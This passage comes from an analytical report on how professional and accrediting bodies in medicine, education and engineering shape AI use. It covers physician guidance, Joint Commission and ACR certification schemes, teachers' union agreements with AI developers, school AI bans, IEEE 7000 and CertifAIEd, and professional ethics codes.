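| Body | What AI may do without a doctor | Who answers for harm | What patients should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB, 2024 | Little: AI should generally not replace a doctor's judgement | The doctor who used the tool | When and how the doctor uses AI, with consent beforehand |
| WMA, 2025 | Some well-defined tasks, although a doctor should review all outputs that shape care | The doctor has final responsibility, but others share legal liability | AI's role, where possible, with a right to refuse where feasible |
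| AMA, June 2026 | Only what the treating physician directs | Whoever the applicable liability rules name | For insurance refusals, the logic and evidence behind the decision |
| ACP, August 2026 | Simple, low-risk decisions, and only rarely | Doctors share responsibility with hospitals for finding and reducing bias | That AI is in use, starting with basics such as an AI note-taker |

The right to refuse may be hard to honour. A patient can decline an AI note-taker but cannot easily opt out of a system that sorts every scan in the hospital by urgency. Where refusal is impossible, the WMA relies instead on keeping patients' data anonymous. Where patients cannot realistically understand the technology, it also suggests "consent for governance", under which they rely on doctors, institutions and regulators to protect them. This is close to the old professional bargain, except that patients must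 also trust the hospital and the regulator.

### Does the doctor make AI safer?

All this guidance assumes that care is better when a doctor oversees the AI. Six physician organisations, including the AMA and the ACP, defended that assumption in a joint statement after Kennedy said AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell dates the statement to 30 September 2026, but ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 October. The groups objected to claims that doctors cannot be trusted to make decisions without first consulting AI. They argued that doctors ask questions, judge patients in context and take responsibility for care. The statement gave doctors no new procedure to follow.

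In a *JAMA* paper that same month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that AI alone would probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than a doctor alone or a doctor working with AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that some of the studies behind the paper were simulations rather than blinded experiments.

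Whyte's objection has some force, because a simulated case may give the model a tidy list of symptoms that a real doctor would have to draw out of a confused or frightened patient. But weak evidence for AI working alone does not show that a doctor's review improves the result. A doctor may catch the model's errors or may overrule it when it is right, and the balance could easily differ between reading a scan and adjusting a drug dose. Henry reports that the AMA's own science council acknowledged in June that AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes is undetermined.

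For now, oversight by a doctor is a reasonable precaution where errors are serious and the tool has little track record with real patients. Whether it continues should depend on how AI alone, doctors alone and the two together compare on each task with real patients. If AI alone did better at some task, requiring a doctor's approval for it would protect doctors' work but give patients worse care.

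### How guidance gains legal force

Medical guidance leads to penalties most clearly when a legislature acts on it. In 2025 the Texas Medical Association backed a state law, Senate Bill 815, that bars insurers from using AI to make all or part of a decision that care is unnecessary or inappropriate. Pierce explains in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that a qualified human must make that decision, and that the Texas Department of Insurance can audit insurers' systems. The association contributed political support and medical knowledge but relied on the state for the power to investigate. Doctors also earn more when insurers approve treatment, although that alone doesn't make the law bad.

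The Texas association later asked the AMA to seek national rules for clinical AI, which led to the AMA's June conditions. Those conditions instruct the AMA on what laws to lobby for and do not yet bind anyone. Delegates also asked for a study of how states might license autonomous AI, although the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

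Courts can also give professional guidance force, though less predictably, since a judge deciding what a competent doctor would have done may look at what the profession recommends. The American College of Radiology (ACR) tries to limit this. In 2026 it approved a formal guideline (a "practice parameter") on imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. In the preamble, the ACR says its guidelines do not set a legal standard of care and warns against using them in litigation over a doctor's decisions.

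The preamble cites two cases that show how uncertain this protection is. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court gave weight to a similar disclaimer and refused to treat an ACR standard on X-ray imaging as a national rule about who may perform the procedure. But in an earlier Arizona case, a concurring opinion called specialty societies' published standards useful for determining a doctor's duty. A guideline can therefore become evidence in a lawsuit even when the society that published it doesn't want it to. The ACR advises doctors who depart substantially from the guideline to consider recording why, which would also help them defend the decision later.

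### What the Joint Commission certifies

Individual doctors cannot do all the checking that guidance calls for. A doctor in a busy clinic usually can't inspect a vendor's test results or measure a tool's error rate across thousands of patients, but a hospital can at least try to do both.

In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-founded non-profit whose members include technology companies. CHAI contributed practices that healthcare organisations and technology providers had agreed on, and the Joint Commission contributed its experience of writing and applying standards. The Joint Commission (2025) announced that the partners aimed to promote good AI practice in more than 80% of American healthcare organisations and programmes.

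The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, on 17 September. The National Law Review describes it as the first formal framework on AI from an American accreditor. CHAI then worked with more than 100 healthcare organisations to turn the guidance into "playbooks", which give hospitals baseline controls to adapt to their circumstances. In June 2026, a week after CHAI released the playbooks, the Joint Commission opened its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification to hospitals and health systems, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

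An applicant must show that it has governance, safeguards, monitoring and training across five areas. The 2025 guidance describes good practice in each area.

- **Governance.** The hospital should have written policies for choosing, introducing and using AI, and a formal group to apply them. At least one named person should have suitable technical expertise, and the hospital's board should receive regular reports. An existing committee can do the job. Its remit should include scheduling and billing software as well as clinical tools.

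- **Data management.** The hospital should encrypt patient data, control who can see it and plan for breaches. Its contracts should limit what a vendor may do with exported data, forbid attempts to re-identify patients and give the hospital a right to audit. Federal privacy law no longer protects data once a hospital has properly removed patients' identities, so these contract terms may be the main protection left.

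- **Risk and bias reduction.** The hospital should ask the vendor about known limitations and about the patients on whom it developed and tested the tool. A model built on data from young, healthy people may fail with older patients. Vendors can supply this information on a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, testing and limits, for which CHAI offers a template. The hospital should also look for bias in its own results.

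- **Monitoring, evaluation and validation.** Checks should be most frequent for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions. The hospital should compare outputs with known values, report persistent errors to the vendor and run an unplanned check if an update might have changed how the tool performs.

- **Transparency, education and training.** Staff should receive training for the particular tool and their role in using it. The hospital should tell patients when AI directly affects their care, "when appropriate", and obtain consent where relevant.

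The Joint Commission's wording on consent is weaker than that of the FSMB, which tells doctors to obtain consent before applying an AI tool to a patient's care. A hospital could follow the Commission's guidance while its doctors fell short of the standard their own licensing boards have endorsed.

The 2025 guidance also had a separate element on reporting harm and near misses. Joint Commission and CHAI asked hospitals to report anonymously to an independent organisation that could spot patterns and warn others. Safety reporting is not one of the certificate's five headings, though it could fall under monitoring. Joint Commission and CHAI defend voluntary reporting partly as a way to avoid new regulation. Like hospital peer review, it offers secrecy to encourage candour. Other hospitals might learn that a tool is dangerous, but a patient or medical board could not use an anonymous report to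 find out where the harm occurred.

The scheme is voluntary, and a hospital that never applies keeps its ordinary accreditation and its access to Medicare payments. It doesn't certify AI products, and Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a law firm, notes that it doesn't judge whether a particular use of AI is appropriate either. Two certified hospitals could buy the same poor tool, and a patient could conclude from the certificate only that each had a process that should detect the problem.

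The National Law Review expects the guidance to inform future accreditation, and Medicare's administrators already allow accreditors to require more than the federal rules do. If the Joint Commission moved even just the monitoring requirements into its main standards, a hospital would have far more to lose by ignoring them.

### A scheme closer to the tool

Radiology has gone further towards measuring how AI performs. The ACR launched its own recognition programme, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), in 2024. It also recognises organisations rather than products, but it covers only medical imaging and requires more work on each model.

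ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires an imaging centre to confirm that it has a governance group, an inventory of the models in use and a cybersecurity or compliance check before any model goes live. Local experts must also assess each model on the centre's own data before the centre adopts it for long-term use. The centre must then monitor the model and register for Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with radiologists' findings.

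Hospitals need to test AI tools locally because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is among their patients. Suppose a tool catches 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. If 15% of scans show a bleed, about 76% of its alerts will be correct. At a hospital where only 3% do, the same software will be correct in about 36% of its alerts. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, say that conditions are often rarer in local practice than in the data behind a product's federal clearance. Radiologists who expect three in four alerts to be correct may start ignoring them if only about one in three is.

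Assess-AI monitors a tool after that first test. A participating site sends the registry the AI's outputs, the radiologists' reports and technical details of each scan, after removing patients' identities. A language model extracts from each report whether the radiologist found the condition. The registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agreed, and shows the site its own trend beside results from other sites. When the two disagree, staff can open the original scan locally and investigate. According to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the registry covers twelve uses, including finding brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures.

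This can reveal problems that a committee would miss. In one scenario from Coombs and colleagues, agreement falls after a scanner's software changes. The site filters its results by scanner and software version, finds that the drop is linked to the change, and raises it with its technical staff and the vendor.

Agreement is a limited measure, though. If 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, a tool that misses ten of them and raises no false alarms still agrees with the radiologists 99% of the time, so sites need to look at missed cases separately from the overall score. The registry also counts it as agreement when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake. This is most likely when the radiologist has seen the AI's answer first and trusted it.

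The problem will get worse as AI starts to draft the reports. The ACR said in July 2026 that it was developing a way to assess report-drafting models in Assess-AI. If a radiologist lightly edits a model's draft, comparing the draft with the final report mostly measures how much the radiologist changed. A fair test would need some scans that a radiologist had read without seeing the draft. The ACR is also a founding member of a consortium in which radiologists grade such models on data withheld from the models' developers, which avoids part of this difficulty.

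The ACR's 2026 practice parameter is more demanding than the ARCH-AI checklist in some respects. It requires centres to agree on acceptable performance before they test a tool, which makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. Anyone using the AI must be qualified to interpret the images without it. It also keeps the "clinical champion", who proposes a new tool, out of the group that reviews the proposal, whereas the ARCH-AI checklist puts a clinical champion in the governance group. The newer rule is better because people who campaign for a product are less likely to judge it impartially.

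Verification is ARCH-AI's weak point. Centres receive recognition by attesting that they meet the criteria, which Coombs and colleagues describe as deliberately not prescriptive. The Joint Commission evaluates applicants itself, so its check is stronger, but the evidence it checks is mostly about policies and procedures. The ACR collects better evidence about performance but relies more on each centre's word. Having outside inspectors read registry data would be stronger than either approach.

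The American College of Radiology (ACR) may be moving towards formal AI accreditation. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reports that the ACR created ARCH-AI as a precursor to accreditation and expects its council to approve the new programme in spring 2027.

Registry data could also influence vendors in a way that disciplining individual doctors cannot. A hospital that sees a tool perform below the national benchmark can demand a correction or decline to renew the contract. The ACR expects developers to use the data to improve later versions. But this pressure depends on hospitals sharing results and being willing to switch products, and it applies only to a narrow set of imaging tools. The practice parameter recommends extra local oversight for generative AI that federal device rules don't cover.

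### Uptake and patient outcomes

In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, became the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission's certificate. According to Hackensack's announcement, the Joint Commission evaluated the network's governance, privacy safeguards, handling of bias, monitoring, communication with patients and staff training. The announcement includes no error rates for the network's AI tools and no figures on whether patients did better or suffered less harm.

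ARCH-AI has had longer to spread. The ACR reported that the first centres outside the United States earned recognition in 2026, but gave no total for participating sites in its July update. Thousands of imaging facilities already send data to the ACR's other registries, so many could join Assess-AI without building new systems. This makes wide uptake plausible, but it is weak evidence of how many centres have joined.

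Neither scheme has yet produced public evidence that it improves patients' health. This is unsurprising for the Joint Commission's certificate, which is only a few months old. Research on monitoring imaging AI is also thin. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, yet they found few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring such tools. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends both ACR schemes as a foundation for local testing. Its argument about method is sensible, but it is not evidence that patients benefit.

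A simple comparison of certified and uncertified hospitals wouldn't show whether certification helps patients. The first applicants are likely to be large, well-funded systems that already took AI governance seriously, so their patients might do better for reasons unrelated to certification. A more convincing study would follow similar hospitals before and after certification, and count missed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and deaths as well as completed policies. Assess-AI could supply some of the data on missed findings, but researchers would still have to find out what happened to the patients.

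## Influence without licensing power in education

Teachers' organisations have less formal power over AI than the bodies that oversee lawyers and doctors. In the United States, state governments license teachers, while school districts employ them and buy most of the software they use. The unions, which are the largest professional bodies in American teaching, can advise members, train them and bargain with employers. But a union cannot take away the licence of a teacher who misuses a chatbot, and it usually has no vote on whether the district buys one. Licensing also covers only part of teaching. Public schools generally have to hire licensed teachers, but anyone may tutor a child, so a company needs no licence to sell parents an AI tutor.

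Some AI tools reach classrooms without a district buying them. In July 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, which is free for American school teachers who sign up with a school email address and proof of their job, according to Education Week (2026). In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI.

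State legislatures can impose AI rules on schools that a teachers' union can only request. News From The States reports that Ohio gave every school district until 1 July to adopt an AI policy, and that a new Idaho law requires that no AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher". A union would have to negotiate that protection separately with each district.

### Scotland's teaching council

The General Teaching Council for Scotland (GTC Scotland) is an independent regulator with powers that teachers' bodies elsewhere lack. It sets the profession's standards, keeps the register of teachers and can remove people from it. In August 2026 it published *Engaging online, AI and expression of views*, a nine-page guide for everyone on the register.

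Under the council's advice on AI, any use by teachers or their pupils must fit the teaching standards, safeguarding practice and the best interests of learners. Teachers should also make sure their tools comply with data protection and copyright law (GTC Scotland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The guide is meant to inform teachers' judgement and prompt them to consider whether they need more training. Like the American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI, it explains existing duties. Any penalty would come from the standards and conduct code, which teachers must read alongside the guide. A teacher who pasted pupils' records into a public chatbot could plausibly face a misconduct case under that code, but the guide is too new for anyone to know whether such cases will follow.

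GTC Scotland has power only over teachers. It doesn't buy software for schools, and the main guidance on whether to use AI in class is the Scottish Government's non-statutory *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*. The guidance, which the teachers' union EIS helped write, lets teachers decide whether, when and how to use AI, within the policies of their school and local authority. A separate national committee negotiates working conditions.

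### What unions and exam bodies have asked for

The National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, adopted a policy statement on AI in 2024. In July 2025 its delegates voted to develop model contract language covering job protection, data collection, training and district policies on ethical use (Education Week, 2025). The policy statement does not bind schools, and the model language would do so only if a local union persuaded a district to put it in a contract. In mid-2025 the unions were still at an early stage of turning their principles into model language.

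The smaller American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has about 1.8 million members, including nurses, and signed a July 2026 letter about AI prescribing. In 2024 it published nine principles for classroom technology, which are also advisory. Its president, Randi Weingarten, has suggested that future strikes could be about intellectual property, employees' data or biased algorithms.

A strike is a serious threat to a school district, but bargaining suits some AI problems better than others. American labour law mostly concerns pay and working conditions, so a contract can readily stop a district from using AI to monitor teachers but is less suited to settling whether a ten-year-old should have an AI tutor. The AFT has instead campaigned on questions of the latter kind. In a May 2026 speech, Weingarten called for schools to ban screens up to second grade (about age eight), keep student-facing AI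 out of elementary schools, and ban "social companion" chatbots for students under 16.

Exam bodies have more direct power because they decide whether a student's work counts. Under the Scottish Qualifications Authority's rule for 2023–24, students could not submit AI output as their own work or cite it as a source. Tes' *Half of educators use AI for teaching, finds SQA survey* reports that 63% of the teachers surveyed agreed with the rule, although some educators read it as a complete ban on students using AI. The rule bound every candidate but was hard to enforce because, unlike a judge who can look up a suspicious citation, an examiner often cannot prove who wrote an essay.

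University quality agencies have therefore concentrated on assessment design. Britain's Quality Assurance Agency advised universities in 2023 to rethink their assessments in response to generative AI, but it left the decisions to them. Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency had more leverage, because universities need its registration to operate. In 2024 it asked every provider for a plan to protect the integrity of its degrees. Because the agency is a government regulator, its power does not show what the profession can do alone.

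### The AFT's academy and its funders

In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train teachers. *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged a combined $23 million over five years for free training and a site in New York. OpenAI pledged $10 million, of which $8 million is direct funding and $2 million is engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, and Anthropic pledged $500,000 for the first year.

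The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about one in ten American teachers, by 2030. The pledges come to less than $58 per educator. That could pay for an online course or a workshop, but not much follow-up help in the classroom.

It is less clear who has the final say over the curriculum. The AFT told its members that educators helped to design the curriculum and test the tools. CBS News credited "AI experts and educators". Both descriptions could be true whether the union controls the courses or the funders have a right to review them. The union appears to run the academy, since Weingarten signs its agreements as AFT president. But a critic's compilation, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), found that the parties had published neither their contracts nor a full account of the money. Those contracts would show whether a funder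 could object to, say, a lesson on when not to use its product. The funders have an interest in what the courses teach because they sell AI to the schools where these teachers work.

The academy planned to start teaching in New York in autumn 2025 and to open more centres in 2030. The AFT's September 2026 announcement includes no count of teachers trained, so outsiders cannot tell whether the academy is on course to train 400,000. The academy's most concrete achievement so far is a contract with two of its funders.

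### A standard that developers signed

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) places duties on the company that makes the product, unlike the bar's rules and the Joint Commission's certificate. Microsoft signed the standard on 7 September 2026, and the unions announced on 10 November that Anthropic had agreed to it. In September the AFT was still negotiating with OpenAI.

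The central promise is that a company will not use students' or teachers' data from its educational products to train or improve any AI model, even after removing names. A narrow exception covers safety features, such as those that detect self-harm or grooming. The ban applies to data the company already holds and continues after the agreement ends. The company must also leave out features designed to make students emotionally attached to a chatbot. If an AI agent can take actions with outside consequences for a student, such as making a purchase, that ability must stay off until the school's administrator enables it.

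These limits apply to a developer's conduct. The ban on training also affects the model itself, but only by removing one source of data. The limits don't cover how capable the model becomes, what tests it must pass before release or what it does for anyone outside a school.

The definition of an educational product narrows the promise further. It excludes general-purpose software for work, communication and search, even if a school pays for it, and it requires an agreement between the company and the school or district. The standard therefore doesn't protect a student who uses an ordinary chatbot on a personal account, and it may not protect a teacher who signs up for a free account on their own. Anthropic separately promises in its terms not to train on conversations in Claude for Teachers.

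The standard has all four parts of oversight, though some are weak:

- **Standard.** The ten principles are fairly specific about data, but many of the safety duties leave the company to decide what is reasonable.
- **Information.** On request, a senior officer must confirm each year that the company kept to the training ban. The company must hold independent security certificates or be working towards them. Microsoft lacks the one for managing AI systems and expects to get it by the end of 2027, nearly 16 months into a two-year agreement.
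- **Judgement.** The academy can allege a breach, but it must give the company reasonable time to fix the problem, and senior representatives must discuss any dispute before the academy acts.
- **Consequence.** The academy or the AFT can remove the company from the scheme and announce it publicly. A district with the terms in its own contract can end that contract over a serious breach that the company fails to fix, and seek damages.

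The district has the most useful remedy, because it is the customer. Under the Microsoft agreement, it must first ask for the terms. The Anthropic terms apply automatically to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which relies on the AFT's account. But the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction signed with Anthropic refers to customers who have "opted in", so a district would be wise to get written confirmation that the terms cover it.

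A company can also leave the Microsoft version of the scheme with 60 days' notice. It would still be banned from training with data it had already collected and bound by any terms in a district's contract, but it would have no new obligations to districts that had not yet signed up.

Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, identifies a weakness in the privacy terms. Once companies remove identities from data on how people use a product, they may use that data to improve the product, but not to train generative models. Research on other kinds of data suggests that AI can often identify people by combining supposedly anonymous details. Sparks also reports that Anthropic warned in August that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might break federal education privacy law. A union cannot give that approval through an agreement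 with a developer.

The children's advocacy group Fairplay objects to the whole arrangement. Its director, Josh Golin, told Common Dreams that the unions "should never have been in this position" and that the Microsoft deal puts an unfair burden on schools. He wants laws that state attorneys general and families can enforce. Weingarten also wants legislation, so they disagree mostly about how much the contract is worth in the meantime. It is worth more than the unions' earlier principles because a court can enforce it, but it may have changed the companies' behaviour less than its publicity suggests. Anthropic had already promised not to train on teachers' conversations when it launched the product, four months before signing, so the union mainly added a way to hold the company to that promise.

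### Who restricted AI in New York and Los Angeles?

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted generative AI in ways that no teachers' union has the power to impose. New York City banned student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade (about age 14) for the school year, but allowed limited use in high schools. The ban covers about 600,000 children. On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

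Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that New York's plan also barred teachers from using AI for grading. The academy's standard commits it to teaching that automated grading should always have human review. An employer can impose a stricter rule on its whole workforce, while the academy can only instruct the teachers who attend.

The AFT claimed some of the credit in its September announcement, which described New York as "adopting our framework" and listed Los Angeles among the places that had adopted a similar one. The New York policy resembles Weingarten's May proposals, especially in keeping most of the youngest children off individual devices, although its AI ban extends beyond elementary school. The resemblance is weaker in Los Angeles, which blocked AI for every age group. These similarities don't show that the union caused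 either decision, and accounts of how the districts decided give most of the credit to parents.

Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, traces both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, gives more detail. In March, New York proposed a traffic-light system that would have left most decisions about students' use to individual teachers. After a backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and put it on hold. One of the groups demanding a moratorium was a coalition of parents, students and teachers formed the previous autumn, months before Weingarten's speech. Some of its teachers belonged to a rank-and-file caucus within the UFT.

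Teachers therefore helped build the pressure in New York, but as campaigners alongside parents. The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, supported the ban, which may have made it easier for the mayor to announce. There is no sign that the union negotiated the ban or could have vetoed it. There is even less evidence of union influence in Los Angeles, where the group Mills Rodrigo names, Schools Beyond Screens, is a parents' organisation. The decision surprised even the school board, according to the headline of *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

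The districts' power has limits too. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York was disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not named the programs, and that officials had little hard data on how much AI its schools used. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, which they could still see. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that switching off generative AI across whole schools may be impossible because companies keep adding it to ordinary software.

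The bans may not last, since both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and were moving towards looser rules by the following August. This time Mulgrew wants teachers with AI training to examine classroom tools before New York considers lifting its ban. That would give the profession a real part in the decision only if the city agrees to wait for the teachers' verdict.

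## Technical standards and certification from engineering societies

Engineering societies try to reach a whole industry by writing technical standards that any company, buyer or legislature may adopt, whereas the teachers' academy had to negotiate its terms with one company at a time.

A standard drafted by a private engineering society can become binding law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building steam boilers in the 1910s, when boilers still exploded regularly, and most American states later wrote it into law. It helped that engineers could measure pressure and wall thickness and see which boilers burst. There is no equally settled test for whether an AI system is safe, and the best-known AI ethics standard from an engineering society sets out a process for designing a product, not requirements for how the finished product must perform.

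A volunteer working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) spent five years on the standard IEEE 7000-2021. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) reports that the group had more than 30 experts and received over 1,000 written comments and change requests. Sarah Spiekermann was the group's vice-chair and wrote the early drafts. Much of the published explanation of the standard's method therefore comes from one of its designers.

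### IEEE 7000 applied to a shop's app

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the process with an app that tracks where customers are inside a fashion shop trying to attract older people.

Before the work starts, the company's leaders must commit time and money to it. They also appoint a "Value Lead", who knows enough ethics and engineering to guide the team but doesn't take over responsibility for the result. The team then describes what the app will do, where people will use it and which outside companies will supply parts of it.

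Next, the team lists everyone the app could affect, including non-users, who are easy to overlook. A telemedicine start-up in the 2020 paper planned to send patients to highly rated specialists, and its list of 20 stakeholders included young doctors who had not had time to earn a good rating.

The team and the stakeholders' representatives then discuss three questions, each drawn from a moral theory:

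- What good and harm would the app do if people used it widely? (utilitarianism)
- How would it change the character of the people it affects in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which principles does the team think too important for society to lose? (duty ethics)

The team can add a fourth question if the local culture has its own ethical tradition.

Students in Vienna looked for the main ethical issue raised by technology in a shop. One group had read a standard list of values for technology and named privacy. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to older customers. They chose helpfulness, because customers wanted staff to reach them quickly and cared less about privacy if they got something useful in return. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that ready-made lists can bias a team. The exercise is weak evidence for this, because the second group also talked to customers,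 which may have mattered more than avoiding the list.

The team sorts the answers into "core values" and the specific qualities that support them. For helpfulness, these qualities include reaching staff quickly and finding one's way around the shop. Stakeholders rarely think of every aspect of a value, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values against seven criteria, such as whether the product is good for society and whether the company is using people merely as a means. Existing law and ethical guidelines also affect the ranking, and could move privacy back above helpfulness regardless of what the customers said.

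Each pair of value and quality then becomes a requirement that someone can test. The team asks what might prevent the company from meeting the requirement, which the standard calls a threat, and designs a control against it. For the shop, two of these chains might look like this:

| Core value and quality | Requirement | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: quick access to staff | An assistant reaches a customer within two minutes of a press on the help button | Too few assistants on busy days | Hire more staff for those days |
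| Privacy: informed consent | Customers can consent easily, using information that a layperson understands | People accept a long notice without reading it | Show a short notice and keep tracking off until the customer agrees |

The two-minute limit and the threats are illustrations, but the help button, the extra staff and the consent requirement come from Spiekermann and Winkler. The method covers decisions outside the software, such as hiring staff, because a help button is useless if nobody answers it. For riskier products, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records whatever risk remains.

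All of this goes into a numbered "Value Register". Anyone with access can trace a feature back to the value behind it, or find a requirement the company dropped. After launch, the team records whether the expected benefits appeared and repeats the analysis if the app causes an unexpected problem.

A register would help an investigator because it shows what the company knew and when. But the company keeps the register, and even a complete one can document a bad decision. For example, an auditor could confirm that managers followed every step when they ranked privacy ninth.

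### How well the method works

The case studies suggest that the method makes people think of more problems. Individual stakeholders named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who examined the telemedicine platform found 54 ways it could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams detected ten times as many potential harms as with ordinary development methods. But people only imagined these harms, so a longer list doesn't show that the finished product hurt fewer people.

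The method is also hard to adopt late. The telemedicine start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, but was willing to use it again. Researchers can also apply parts of it to a finished AI product. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) used it to find which values a career-counselling chatbot's conversations undermined, and to connect each problem to a feature of the system.

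IEEE 7000 fits a general-purpose model less well. The shop's team could visit one shop and talk to its customers, whereas a frontier developer would have to anticipate the needs of everyone who might use its model, whatever the purpose. The companies that build products on the model are better placed to do the analysis, but Spiekermann and Winkler say that the standard needs partners who will open their systems to inspection, and concede that such partners are often unavailable. A small firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Google has little power to demand that access.

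### What a CertifAIEd mark covers

IEEE's standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), also runs CertifAIEd, which certifies individual AI products. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* describes four phases: the company and IEEE agree on the scope, experts profile the product's ethical risks, the company submits evidence against the criteria that fit those risks, and a successful product receives the mark. The four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

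IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*, written by a data scientist at the city's utility group, describes a 2021 pilot at Wien Energie, an energy supplier the group owns. The company receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day, and the assessed software sorts them into about 15 categories. Staff still read each email before they reply. Five IEEE experts rated how likely the software was to undermine each of 26 values. They judged the overall risk low and applied only part of one criteria set, accountability. That part contained 43 criteria, ranging from error analysis to human authority over the system, and the company submitted a 150-page file of evidence in response. The experts commented on each criterion and approved the product.

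IEEE's certification examines a product more closely than the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals does. But the experts who assessed Vienna's email sorter did not apply the privacy criteria, although customers' emails contain personal information. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) announced the result as a first for a city. A resident could easily take that as a judgement on Vienna's use of AI in general, although the experts had assessed only the email sorter.

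The scheme's assessors start with 26 set values, whereas IEEE 7000 teams are supposed to put such lists aside. A fixed list suits certification because assessors should treat applicants alike, but it could miss something like the older shoppers' wish for help. The testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) says the criteria derive from IEEE 7000, while IEEE SA traces the scheme to a separate ethics certification programme. Either way, a product can earn the mark even if its maker did not follow IEEE 7000 from the start.

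At least two products have earned IEEE certification. One is Vienna's, and the other is customs software from the Austrian start-up Digicust, which TÜV SÜD certified in 2024 after a process of about a year. IEEE SA's registry of certified products may list others, but IEEE's European site still gives Vienna as its notable example.

Unless many product certificates have gone unannounced, IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme has so far trained far more assessors than it has certified products. IEEE had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries in November 2024, according to Business Wire, and IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* now lists about 300. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification* has a separate registry, which held about 240 names in late November 2026, many of them also on the first list. People in this registry must have a year's experience of using AI at work, take a course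 and pass an exam. Self-study costs non-members $1,448, and the certificate lasts three years.

IEEE SA now offers a cheaper option that may give those assessors more work. *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* explains that a licensed assessor can do a basic review, and the company pays $499 a year to list its product as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". It also states that such a product does not meet the requirements for certification. Few shoppers or council officials will know the difference between "assessed with" and "certified", and both labels carry the same brand.

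The newest part of the scheme covers children's products. IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) combines IEEE 7000 with IEEE 2089, a standard on age-appropriate design. These products should be easier to assess than AI ethics in general, because the assessors know who the users are and can ask what harms children.

### Three ethics codes and their penalties

Engineering and computing societies also write codes of conduct for their members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society, last rewrote its code in 2018. Under the code, members should evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care with machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either keep reassessing those risks while it is in use or not deploy it. This would be a demanding rule for frontier developers, who sometimes discover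 what a model can do only after training it. In 2023 the ACM's policy council added principles for generative AI. One is that no high-risk system should operate without adequate safeguards and a human in the loop.

In Britain, the code of BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, requires members to have due regard for public health, privacy, security and the wellbeing of others, and to take on only work within their competence. These duties apply to a member who sells a hospital an AI model without understanding its limits, whether or not the code mentions AI.

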